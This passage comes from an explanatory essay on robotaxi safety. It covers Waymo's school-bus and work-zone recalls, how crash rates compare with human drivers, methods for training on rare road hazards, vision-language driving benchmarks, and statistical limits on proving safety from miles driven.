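The school-bus update has had the longest public test. NHTSA opened its first inquiry on 17 October 2025, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025), and Waymo finished installing the update a month later. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that in December the company said its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. But BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district had already counted at least five violations after Waymo told it about a fix.

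A later incident resulted from a person's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to a preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Changing the software so that it no longer tried to get out of the bus's way could not prevent this mistake.

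On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to check whether an earlier recall had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is some evidence of progress, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to record the violation.

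Other repairs may have worked better. None of the later recalls concerns towed trucks, poles or chains, though such crashes may have continued without prompting a recall. The problems that came back involved school buses and closed lanes, where the software must infer that someone has temporarily changed the rules of the road. A chain is an obstacle wherever it hangs, but the meaning of a few cones depends on how a crew has arranged them and what is happening nearby. This pattern is tentative because eight recalls are a small sample and Waymo's freeway service was still fairly new.

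The growth of the fleet also means that a rising count of recalls doesn't establish a rising rate of failure. The February 2024 recall covered 444 cars and the November 2026 recalls covered 4,488, about ten times as many. If each car drove as far as before, the fleet could have ten times as many incidents without its software getting any worse.

Whether repairing one case at a time can succeed depends on how many kinds of mistake there are. Suppose a fleet makes a mistake once every 10,000 miles on average, and engineers permanently fix each kind after it happens once. If there are 1,000 equally common kinds, each happens once every 10 million miles, and the engineers will have fixed more than 99% of them after 50 million miles. If there are 100,000 kinds, each happens once every billion miles, and the engineers will have fixed only about 5% after 50 million miles and 24% after 271 million,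 roughly Waymo's total by June 2026.

This example is too pessimistic in assuming that each repair fixes just one kind of mistake, since a general rule to slow down near any unexplained row of cones would cover thousands of layouts. It also assumes, too optimistically, that repairs always work and never cause new problems, whereas the August 2025 release did cause new ones. The freeway record suggests that either the June repair was too narrow or some of the later incidents had causes it did not address, but the public accounts don't show which.

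### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo's overall crash record is the strongest evidence in its favour. According to Engadget, the company says its cars have 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* gives a similar pedestrian crash rate, 13 times lower than that of human drivers, based on 170 million driverless miles. Rivers cites a newer Waymo figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

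All these figures come from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in its cars looking safe. They compare the company's crashes per mile with an estimate for human drivers, so that estimate needs to cover similar roads and conditions. If it included more rural roads or storms, Waymo would look safer than it is. The comparison also depends on which crashes are counted. People often don't report minor collisions, whereas Waymo has to report many of its own to the regulator, which could make its cars look worse. Serious injuries are a fairer measure because fewer of them go unrecorded.

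Even so, a poor benchmark is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because it would have to overstate the human rate more than twelvefold to produce a 92% reduction on its own. Deaths are much rarer than serious injuries, so a fleet needs many more miles before anyone can reliably compare its death rate with the human rate.

A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows both the advantage of fast reactions and the difficulty of judging a single case. A Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The model starts from the moment the hazard appeared, but NHTSA notes that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.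 In those surroundings, a careful driver might already have been going slower than 17 mph, which would make the comparison less favourable to Waymo.

A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers is even harder for crashes with animals. Human drivers hit a great many animals, but few people report running over a cat, and the number of kangaroo collisions in Australia is a poor guide to how often drivers hit cats in San Francisco. The nine animal crashes Waymo reported in a year could therefore be more or fewer than human drivers would have had over the same miles.

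A driverless fleet can have a low average crash rate and still fail repeatedly in strange ways. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, 95 from common causes such as distraction, drink and speeding, and 5 in unusual situations. A driverless fleet that prevents 95% of the first group but has twice as many of the second would have 4.75 + 10 = 14.75 crashes over the same distance. That is 85% fewer than the human drivers, but about two-thirds of the remaining crashes would happen in unusual situations, and many of those would look like mistakes no competent person would make.

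Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. The closed-lane incidents and the 12 school-bus citations involved no collisions, so they don't count against Waymo in these comparisons. Crash rates also omit such behaviour by human drivers, who pass school buses illegally too. In the Austin incident of January 2026, a Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the stopped bus.

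An average also doesn't show how failures cluster. Millions of human drivers make errors mostly independently, but the cars in a robotaxi fleet share their software. Seven Waymo cars made a similar mistake among the cones in the Bay Area on a single day, so road crews can't assume that one car's mistake is an isolated case. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's ban applied to freeways, while Waymo's cars continued to operate normally on city streets. The state restricted driving in the conditions where one failure kept recurring, although nobody had yet been hurt.

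## Adding rare cases to the training data, and using models with broader knowledge

Fixing a fleet's mistakes one at a time means waiting for each kind to happen on the road, so developers also try to prepare the software for rare cases in advance. They can give more weight to the rare examples they already have, search their recordings for more, or generate artificial ones. They can also start from a vision-language model, which may have learned about rare hazards, such as kangaroos, from the internet. Researchers have reported gains on some rare cases from all these methods, but much of the recent evidence on driving comes from companies in the field or their research partners.

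### Making rare examples count for more

Reweighting multiplies the error on each example by a weight before averaging:

average error = (weight 1 × error 1 + weight 2 × error 2 + … + weight N × error N) / N

In the earlier example, ten kangaroo images in a million added only 0.00007 to the average error, even though the model got all ten wrong. Giving each a weight of 10,000 raises that to 0.69. The other images, which the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence, add about 0.01, so learning to recognize the kangaroos can reduce the average error far more than improving on the other images.

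Resampling has a similar effect, but it shows the kangaroo images more often instead of weighting them. If each appears 10,000 times, kangaroos make up about 9% of the training images. Training is steadier than with weighting because kangaroos appear in every batch. With batches of 1,000 images, resampling puts about 90 kangaroo images in each one, whereas a heavily weighted kangaroo image would turn up in about 1% of batches and dominate those.

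Repeating the same ten kangaroo pictures doesn't remove the features they share by chance. Suppose a network can detect 10,000 irrelevant features, such as a fence or a cloudy sky, and each occurs independently in half of all images. The chance that all ten pictures share a particular feature is 1 in 1,024, so about ten features will appear in all of them by luck. Only about one in 1,000 other images has all ten of those features, so the network can label the training images almost perfectly using these features alone. This is overfitting, which means learning accidental patterns in the training examples that don't hold elsewhere. With 30 different pictures, there would almost certainly be no irrelevant feature that all of them shared by luck, but real features often occur together, so real training needs more pictures.

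Large weights also cause false alarms. If the true chance that a shape is a kangaroo is *p*, training with a weight of *w* on kangaroos pushes the classifier's confidence towards

*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose one in 10,000 brown shapes beside the road is a kangaroo and the rest are bushes. If kangaroos had a weight of 10,000, the classifier would give each shape about a 50% chance of being a kangaroo. In 2019, Cui and colleagues proposed less extreme weights, reasoning that each extra image of a class adds less than the one before. They replace the number of images *n* with an effective number, (1 − *β*ⁿ) / (1 − *β*). If *β* is 0.999, ten images count as about ten, but a million count as only 1,000. With ten kangaroo images and a million others, each kangaroo image would then have about 100 times the weight of each other image, instead of the 100,000 times needed to balance the two groups.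 Cui and colleagues reported that their weights improved accuracy on long-tailed image collections.

Developers can also balance a dataset by discarding common examples, but this may throw away useful variety. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the robotaxi developer Motional tried this on a driving dataset in which roadworks were over-represented. When they capped roadworks at 20% of the training clips, their model's planning score fell from 73.1 to 68.1 out of 100. The cap also made the dataset smaller, which could explain some or all of the drop.

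### Finding rare objects in recordings

Class weights don't help when rare objects have the same label as common ones, for example when long trucks are labeled "vehicle". Jiang and colleagues at Waymo therefore ranked objects by how unusual they looked to a detector.

They first trained a detector on 10% of the training recordings in Waymo's public dataset, using human labels. The detector then found objects in the other 90% and condensed each one into a list of features, *x*. A second network, called a normalizing flow, estimated how common such features were. It learned a reversible transformation that turns the scattered features into a bell-shaped cloud, whose density has a known formula. If the transformation moves *x* to the point *z* in that cloud, then

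ln *p*(*x*) = ln *p*(*z*) + ln |det(d*z*/d*x*)|

The last term corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around *x*. An object's rareness score is −ln *p*(*x*). With one feature and no stretching or squeezing, an object five standard deviations from the centre would have about 1/270,000 of the density at the centre, and its score would be 12.5 points higher than that of an object at the centre.

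Some objects look odd only because the sensors barely detect them. The most successful version therefore excluded objects with 200 or fewer laser points and those at least 50 m away. People labelled the 1,268 top-ranked objects, about 3% of the objects in the remaining recordings, and software labelled the rest. The researchers then retrained the detector. Vehicles longer than 7 m made up 32% of the objects selected this way, compared with 2.6% of a random selection.

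Jiang and colleagues report a 30.97% improvement on rare objects. This is a relative gain in average precision on vehicles longer than 7 m, which rose 13.5 percentage points, from 0.436 to 0.571. The lower score came from a detector that also had human labels for 13% of the data, but without the mining method's targeted selection. A detector trained on human labels for all the data scored 0.602. The mining method scored 0.612 when it selected twice as many objects and 0.606 when it selected three times as many. Its main benefit is therefore cheaper labelling, since about 16% of the labels were enough to match the detector trained on all of them.

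Part of the gain came from the labelling software. When the detector labelled the remaining objects instead, selecting by density scored 0.483 on long vehicles. Choosing the objects with the largest predicted boxes scored slightly higher, at 0.498, but improved results less for ordinary vehicles. The test uses length as a stand-in for rarity, so it doesn't measure how well the method finds other kinds of unusual object.

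Mining can't select an object the detector missed. If the detector treats a kangaroo as background, there are no features to score. No search method can find objects that were never recorded, such as wild kangaroos in driving data from Phoenix.

Vision-language models now do some of this searching. For nuReasoning, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the difficulty of clips from 1 to 10, and people reviewed those that scored 5 or higher. They confirmed 82% of the reviewed clips as real long-tail scenarios. But hazards that Gemini missed may never have reached the reviewers, which matters because the researchers later used the dataset to test Gemini.

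### Generating rare scenes

A simulator can produce scenes that nobody has recorded. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving "world model", software that generates what a car's sensors would record during a drive. The team is from the Chinese delivery company Meituan and two research institutions. A user specifies each object's position and class and can add a picture and a written description. The model generates matching camera video and lidar data.

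Their test case was a truck carrying large trees, whose branches hide almost all of the truck from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings contained fewer than five clips of one. To adapt the generator, the team resampled the training clips so that half showed the rare truck and half showed ordinary driving. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the generator's original internal numbers unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers normally has a million values to adjust. LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, and if these measure 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, training adjusts only 16,000 values. Adjusting fewer values leaves less room to memorise a few clips or damage what the model has already learned.

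The team then generated 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks and added them to 50,000 real clips. A detector trained on the real clips alone found 1.0% of the trucks in the test, while one trained on the combined set found 69.7%. The score on ordinary objects barely changed, from 66.7 to 66.8 out of 100.

That is a very large gain from a 1% increase in data, but the test contained only 99 marked boxes, so the detector went from finding one to finding 69. At ten frames a second, a single truck in view for ten seconds could supply all of them. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether the boxes came from real recordings or, if they did, whether those recordings were separate from the clips used to adapt the generator. If they were the same clips, the detector may have learned to recognise a few particular trucks. The experiment also did not compare this detector with one trained on the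 real truck clips repeated many times, so it doesn't show how much the generator added beyond what repetition would achieve.

Generated objects don't always look as requested. The team had a vision-language model compare objects in the generated video with the pictures supplied for them. It classified them as the same object 62.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for real video and 13.4% for an earlier generator. A detector trained on generated trucks could also learn to recognise traces that the generator leaves, such as unnatural edges, and then miss real trucks, which don't have them. Only a test on separate real recordings can rule this out.

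There is better evidence that generated images are useful for testing. In *CoLT-Drive*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to insert unusual objects into photographs of roads. The team works at NVIDIA, which sells chips and software for self-driving cars. It tested 13 models on 75 of the edited images and on 75 real photographs of unusual situations. For 70 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the same model scored higher on both sets. The rankings were therefore similar, although that doesn't establish that training on such images would work equally well.

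### Cases nobody thought to request

Waymo announced its own world model in 2026, which can reportedly generate scenes such as an elephant on the road. Someone still has to think of asking for the elephant, however realistic it looks. With M4World, a person also had to choose the tree-hauling truck and adapt the generator to it.

A generator trained on recordings will tend to produce rare things about as rarely as they appear in the recordings, unless someone requests them. For example, 300,000 hours of driving contain about 108 million ten-second clips. If five of them show a tree-hauling truck, a generator that reproduces those frequencies would show such a truck in about one of every 20 million clips.

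Engineers can create many more scenes than they could imagine individually by combining objects, positions, places and weather at random. A list of 1,000 objects, 20 positions, 50 places and 10 kinds of weather gives 10 million scenes. Running the driving software through these scenes can reveal failures that engineers did not expect. But the scenes can contain only objects on the list, so if it omits kangaroos, the software won't be tested on them. A language model could suggest a much longer list, drawing on whatever people have written about.

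The movement has to be right too. A generator that has learned how deer move near roads, but not how kangaroos do, may produce a kangaroo that walks. A detector could learn from it what kangaroos look like, but the distance error that Volvo's engineers found would not appear, because the animal's feet would stay on the ground.

### The argument from broad knowledge

Many developers hope that vision-language models will make some of this work unnecessary. *UniUGP* (2025), from a ByteDance research team, attributes failures in rare situations partly to driving systems' limited knowledge of the world, which pretrained models could broaden. The internet has many pictures of kangaroos and descriptions of how they move, so a model trained on this material should need no driving footage of kangaroos to deal with one on the road.

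For this to work, the model has to recognise the animal in a road scene, locate it, anticipate its movement and choose a suitable action, all in time for the car to respond. ByteDance's system combines internet knowledge with training on a specially prepared collection of long-tail driving videos.

nuReasoning tests several of these steps. It contains 20,000 clips, each 20 seconds long, from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. Huang and colleagues gave models images from several cameras and asked 16,437 questions about scenes kept out of training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, before and after training on nuReasoning.

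| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about positions and distances | 69.2 | 47.9 | 93.3 |
| Multiple-choice questions about driving decisions | 54.9 | 44.9 | 74.4 |
| Judging the risk of alternative actions | 38.3 | 47.2 | 83.4 |
| Giving an object's coordinates | 2.4 | 0.3 | 52.2 |
| Predicting a path to within 1 m on average over five seconds | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

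So general knowledge gave the models a rough understanding of many scenes, but almost no ability to state where things were in measurements a car could use. This weakness may matter less in a car with lidar, but other sensors can't as easily make up for poor predictions of movement. Training on nuReasoning raised Qwen's score on multiple-choice questions about movement from 74.9% to 92.5% and reduced the average error in its predicted paths from 426 m to 16 m. But 16 m is still several car lengths, far too large an error for planning a path around a moving animal.

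The table probably overstates the benefit of training. Qwen was trained on the same kinds of questions as those in the test, so some of its gain may come from learning the expected answers and coordinate system. Gemini models also produced the first drafts of many of the labels, which people then checked. But Gemini helped select the clips, so the test may leave out scenes it would not have flagged as unusual.

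Broader knowledge did help when the researchers built it into training for driving. They trained a small vision-language model to plan a car's path five seconds ahead, then trained another version that also learned from written explanations of the scenes, the driving decisions and the risks of alternatives. They calculated the planning score for each clip as

score = collision × road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the recorded drive)

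Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, and the average is scaled to 100. The first two parts are multipliers, so a plan that causes a collision or leaves the drivable area loses credit for everything else. The explanations raised the score from 65.0 to 73.1. Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that had not trained on this dataset, scored 50.5. In these tests the other road users repeated their recorded movements, so the scores don't measure how well a car would handle people reacting to it.

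Waymo's long-tail dataset, WOD-E2E, lets a model score well with a plan that differs from the recorded drive. It has 4,021 driving segments, and the task is to plan the next five seconds. Xu and colleagues had experts rate three possible paths from 0 to 10 at one moment in each segment, then scored a model's plan by how closely it matched the paths the experts preferred. This suits cases such as a flock of birds on the road, where braking and steering aside may both be reasonable. It also allows a car to go partly off the road to avoid an emergency, which other scoring methods often penalise heavily.

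The top entries on the dataset's public leaderboard include both vision-language models and planners built from more conventional image networks, so broad knowledge doesn't seem to be essential for doing well on it. But this is weak evidence about whether broad knowledge is needed to handle unfamiliar objects, because much of the dataset consists of difficult but familiar situations.

### Naming an object and choosing what to do

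A model can correctly name a kangaroo, a ladder or a plastic bag and still choose the wrong action. CoLT-Drive tests the choice of action, using 29 road scenes and 50 kinds of object, including deer, shopping trolleys, potholes and flat pieces of cardboard. Most of the objects are inserted 15 to 35 m ahead of the car. For each of 3,536 images, the model chooses one of five speed actions, such as "slow down" or "stop", and one of five steering actions, such as "keep lane" or "nudge left". Both must be among the answers that human reviewers agreed were acceptable.

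Some objects look alike but require different actions. For instance, a car should slow down and steer around a pothole but can drive over a dark stain. An object's position also affects what the car should do. If a dog is on the left of the lane, the car should move right to avoid it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.0% overall without training specific to the task, which is good evidence that broad knowledge can carry over to driving decisions. On the images that kept the surrounding traffic, it chose acceptable actions for 92% of people and animals, 92% of harmless objects and 79% of road hazards, but only 65% of solid objects such as ladders and loose wheels. Solid objects usually require the car to slow down and also steer to the correct side.

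A high score on animals may not require much knowledge of animals. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 99.7% on people and animals but 13.8% on solid objects. A model that slows down for anything unusual and stays in its lane could produce these scores, because that response suits a deer but not a ladder on one side of the lane. The response is still useful in a car, as long as the car doesn't brake hard for every shadow.

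### When training for driving makes a model worse

GPT-5.5 is too large to run in a car, so Tang and colleagues also tried to adapt a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B. They used LoRA to train it on about 200,000 examples of mostly routine driving. Its score rose from 12.4% to 58.3% on a separate set of ordinary driving examples, but fell from 50.3% to 32.4% on the rare objects.

The model seems to have learned to choose common actions and take cues from the surrounding traffic, rather than simply forgetting what things are. Training left the part that processes images unchanged, and the model's score on written questions about driving situations fell only from 79.6% to 74.1%. When the researchers removed the other vehicles from the images, its score on rare objects dropped from 34.6% to 30.2%, while the original model's score rose slightly. A car slowing down ahead is a useful cue in ordinary traffic,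 but there may be no other cars on the road when a deer appears.

The team restored the lost performance by blending the weights of the original and driving-trained models. They then added several small LoRA modules, using training that encouraged them to specialise in routine driving, planned manoeuvres or sudden hazards. The resulting model scored 60.8% on rare objects and 52.8% on ordinary driving. On 75 real photographs, it chose acceptable actions in 46 cases, compared with 37 for the original model and 23 for the one trained on driving alone.

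The new model answered "slow down" for 85% of the images with inserted objects. Its score rose from 36% to 83% on people and animals but fell from 30% to 22% on solid objects. The researchers designed both the test and the method that did well on it, so an outside group would need to repeat the comparison. But NVIDIA's own Alpamayo finished behind two general-purpose models, so the test doesn't appear to favour the company's products.

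### Speed and invented objects

Vision-language models can write out their reasoning before choosing an action, but this takes time. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a planner that did so took 1,712 milliseconds per decision and scored 70.2. A similar planner that was trained on the same kind of explanations but didn't write any while driving took 202 milliseconds and scored 70.9.

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 24 m in 1.7 seconds and then needs another 14 m to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². It would therefore need 38 m in total and would hit an animal standing 35 m ahead. With the faster planner, it would stop in about 17 m. Longer reasoning may still be useful when a car has already stopped, for example to work out what a police officer wants. But Wagner and colleagues report that reasoning models do not yet follow their own reasoning when driving, so the written reasoning isn't always a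 reliable guide to what the car will do.

These models can also report things that aren't there. Some of the ORIC questions on which GPT-5 did badly were about absent objects. CoLT-Drive uses harmless objects to test whether models overreact to something real, so a good score on them doesn't show that a model won't report nonexistent objects. Even a low error rate could be a problem in continuous use. A model that examines two images a second and reports a nonexistent object in one of every 1,000 will do so about once every eight minutes.

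Lidar can catch some of these errors. If a model reports a sheep on the road that isn't there, for example, the lidar will detect no object in that spot. But lidar doesn't help when the model correctly detects a police officer and makes up the meaning of the officer's gesture.

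## How much evidence shows that rare failures are rare enough

Showing that a self-driving car is safe enough for public roads requires an estimate of how often it fails in real traffic, which a better score on rare objects doesn't provide. The worst failures are so infrequent that even a very long driving record may contain none. A record with no such failures still limits how high their rate could plausibly be.

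### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, and the true chance of a death on any one mile is *p*. If the miles are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*pn*)

This chance is about 5% when *pn* = 3. A higher death rate would make a clean record even less likely, so statisticians use

*p* = 3 / *n*

as the 95% upper bound on the rate. The true rate may be far lower, but the record can't show that.

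The same rule applies to encounters. A car that has met 50 kangaroos and avoided them all might still hit up to about 6% of the kangaroos it meets. Driving millions more miles without meeting one doesn't lower that figure.

In 2016, the research organisation RAND published Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, which applied this reasoning to US road deaths. The report used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Setting 3 / *n* equal to that rate gives

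*n* = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the necessary distance, about 275 million miles, and at the time no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

Waymo has since passed RAND's figure, but it did so while carrying the public. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that they add about 50 million miles a quarter. In late October, Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million, according to Sina Auto's *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026). At 50 million miles a quarter, the total would have reached about 350 million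 by early December.

If there had been no deaths in 350 million miles, the upper bound would be 0.86 deaths per 100 million miles, which is below the human rate. But at least one fatal crash has involved a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human rate also includes deaths in crashes where one of the drivers was not at fault, so a fair comparison has to include such crashes in both rates or exclude them from both.

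Each death raises the mileage needed. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) warns that the usual bell-curve approximation is inaccurate for so few events, but an exact calculation is easy. With one death, a fleet needs 435 million miles to bring the upper bound down to the human rate. With two it needs 578 million, and with ten about 1.6 billion. On this measure, Waymo's record doesn't yet show that its cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, though they may well be. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, where Waymo drives little or not at all.

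Showing a modest improvement takes much more driving. RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers. Over that distance, about 55 people would die at the human rate and about 44 at the lower one. The second number would typically vary by about 6.6 through chance alone, and 95% confidence requires a gap of 1.65 times that, or 11 deaths. Liu and Feng mention demands that self-driving cars be up to 100 times safer than people. Showing that would take 27.5 billion miles, even with no deaths.

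Comparing rates of serious injury takes far fewer miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show a lower rate. Waymo has driven far more than that, with very few such crashes.

Tesla's record is too short for a useful estimate of its death rate. The company claims 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that this may include miles with a human supervisor. Even if all of them were driverless and free of deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

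### Why updates and new cities weaken the record

The rule of three assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion. Waymo changes both. Suppose a fleet has driven 350 million miles without a death, but has used ten successive software versions for 35 million miles each. The current version's record alone gives an upper bound of 8.6 deaths per 100 million miles, about eight times the human rate.

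Discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict, because most of the software usually stays the same. But engineers have to judge how much of the old record still applies, and they can be wrong. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, introduced the school-bus fault.

At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would take about 16 months to drive the 275 million miles needed to check one software version's death rate, and less than a month to drive the 14 million needed to check its serious injury rate. A company can therefore find out whether an update has caused a large rise in serious injuries, but it will usually have replaced the update long before it can check the death rate.

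A new city raises the same problem, because roads differ in how dangerous they are. Waymo's benchmark for serious-injury crashes by human drivers is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. In Atlanta, where the benchmark is 0.22, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026 without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time by chance. Waymo's better record elsewhere is a good reason to expect it to do well in Atlanta, but the Atlanta miles alone are too few to prove that it does.

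Waymo keeps adding such places. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) lists expansions in Nashville, Orlando, San Diego, Los Angeles and the Bay Area in one week.

Existing safety evidence can be as limited for a new type of road as for a new city. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, not freeways, so it provides no direct evidence about the freeway work zones that led to California's ban.

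Strigini also raises the ethics of transferring risk between current and future users. If developers must drive a fleet on public roads to show that it is safe, the people on those roads at the time take a risk that later passengers avoid. Weapons developers have even less evidence, because they can't collect hundreds of millions of miles of everyday use.

### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

The rule of three measures a fleet's failure rate but doesn't show whether the fleet can improve. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) describes the usual method of improvement as "drive/fail/fix", in which engineers drive until something goes wrong, fix the cause and resume driving. Koopman argues that this method may stop being effective before a fleet is safe enough.

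He assumes that, once engineers have fixed the common problems, the remaining failures have a very large number of causes. He also assumes that each cause is so rare that most will not appear even in a long test, but that together they are still frequent enough to matter. His last assumption is that a repair removes only the cause that prompted it. If all this is true, fixing every observed cause barely reduces the total failure rate.

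Two imaginary fleets extend the earlier example about repairing mistakes one at a time. Each has one dangerous failure per million miles, and within each fleet all the causes are equally common. Each fleet drives a billion miles, and then engineers permanently repair every cause that has appeared. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), which contains a similar pair of examples, estimates that a billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

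| | 10 causes | 100,000 causes |
|---|---|---|
| How often each cause produces a failure | Every 10 million miles | Every 100 billion miles |
| Failures in a billion miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Different causes observed | 10 | About 995 |
| Failure rate after the repairs | Almost zero | One per 1.01 million miles |

In the second fleet, the engineers make almost 100 times as many repairs and reduce the failure rate by 1%. They would need about 69 billion miles of driving to halve the rate, which would take roughly 350 years at Waymo's current pace.

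Failures in a real fleet probably have both common and rare causes, so early progress can be misleading. Suppose half of the failures come from 10 causes and the other half from 100,000. The first billion miles of driving and repairs would cut the failure rate by slightly more than half. The next billion would cut the remaining rate by only about 0.5%, because the common causes would already be fixed. Koopman calls this limit a ceiling.

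The premise about the number of causes is an empirical claim. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his 2018 slides, but he was more confident in 2026, when he wrote that companies had come to realise there were too many edge cases to catch them all. He wrote that the relevant question is whether they can catch enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

That concession matters because a long list of causes doesn't imply a high failure rate. If the second fleet began with one failure per billion miles instead of one per million, it could have 100,000 unrepaired causes and still be very safe. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes is therefore consistent with Koopman's argument, which is about how much the rate can fall with further repairs.

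### Can one repair fix many causes?

Engineers rarely fix a failure for one scene alone. If a car fails to detect a man carrying a ladder, better training on people carrying things should also help with surfboards and planks. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes how Mobileye bases its approach on this idea. An AI agent called Meteor examines a model's errors and proposes a general explanation in words, for example that the model has trouble detecting pedestrians whose legs or head are hidden. Meteor then searches millions of hours of recordings for more examples, such as people in draped clothing or behind a car bonnet, and can generate extra ones. If the model does unusually badly on these too, Meteor accepts the explanation and uses the examples for training.

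Instead of the average error over all examples, Mobileye's method aims to minimise the average error within the worst *kind* of scene:

choose the model that minimises: the largest value, over all named scenarios *s*, of the average error on variations of *s*

This measure gives little weight to a single odd frame or wrong label and much more to a failure that recurs across many variations of a scenario, however rarely that scenario occurs on the road. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the tail is huge but "enumerable". Their essay gives examples but no measurements of how much the method reduced failures.

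The second fleet shows how much it could matter whether each repair fixes one cause of failure or many. The table is based on the assumptions that the fleet's 100,000 causes fall into families of equal size and that repairing one cause repairs its whole family.

| Causes removed by one repair | Number of families | Reduction in failure rate after a billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% |
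| 10 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100 | More than 99.9% |

So Koopman and Mobileye could agree about how many strange situations exist and still disagree about whether a fleet can learn to handle them. Families of failures are likely to be large when the failures share a visual cause, such as hidden legs. They may be small when the right response depends on local customs or a road crew's intentions. Koopman also warns that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the problem it targets, citing Waymo's trouble with school buses.

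### What data would decide the dispute?

A log of failures sorted by cause would help, together with the miles driven and the date of each repair. The Good–Turing estimate, which earlier predicted how often a fleet would meet new kinds of object, works for failures too:

failure rate from causes not yet seen ≈ number of causes seen exactly once / miles driven

In the fleet with 10 causes, each cause appears about 100 times in a billion miles. None appears exactly once, so the estimated failure rate is zero. In the fleet with 100,000 causes, about 990 appear exactly once over the same distance, so the estimate is 0.99 failures per million miles. The estimate is the failure rate that should remain after engineers repair every cause they have observed, if each repair removes only the cause it targets.

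Engineers can then make the repairs and compare the prediction with the number of failures in the next billion miles. If about 990 failures occur, the repairs were as narrow as Koopman fears. If only 200 occur, the repairs also removed many causes that had not yet appeared. If 1,500 occur, some repairs failed or introduced new faults. Serious crashes are too few for this test, so the log would have to include near misses and traffic violations.

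The comparison is fair only if the cars drive on similar roads in both periods. The investigators also need to assign causes before they know how well the repairs worked. Otherwise they could put every new failure in an old category, such as "construction zone", and report that no new causes had appeared.

The public record doesn't contain enough information for this test. Crash reports generally don't identify the software fault, and recall filings explain only a few faults. Waymo presumably has a much more detailed log, so an outside evaluator with access to it could learn a lot about which side is right.

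### Testing dangerous cases more often than they occur

Simulation can provide more tests than driving, but most random simulation runs will not produce a rare failure. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculate in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that a tester would need 100 billion random runs to estimate a failure probability of one in a billion to within about 10%.

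Importance sampling reduces this number. The tester makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator than on the road, then gives each result a weight that corrects for the change. If a situation has probability *p* on the road and *q* in the simulator, its weight is

*w* = *p* / *q*

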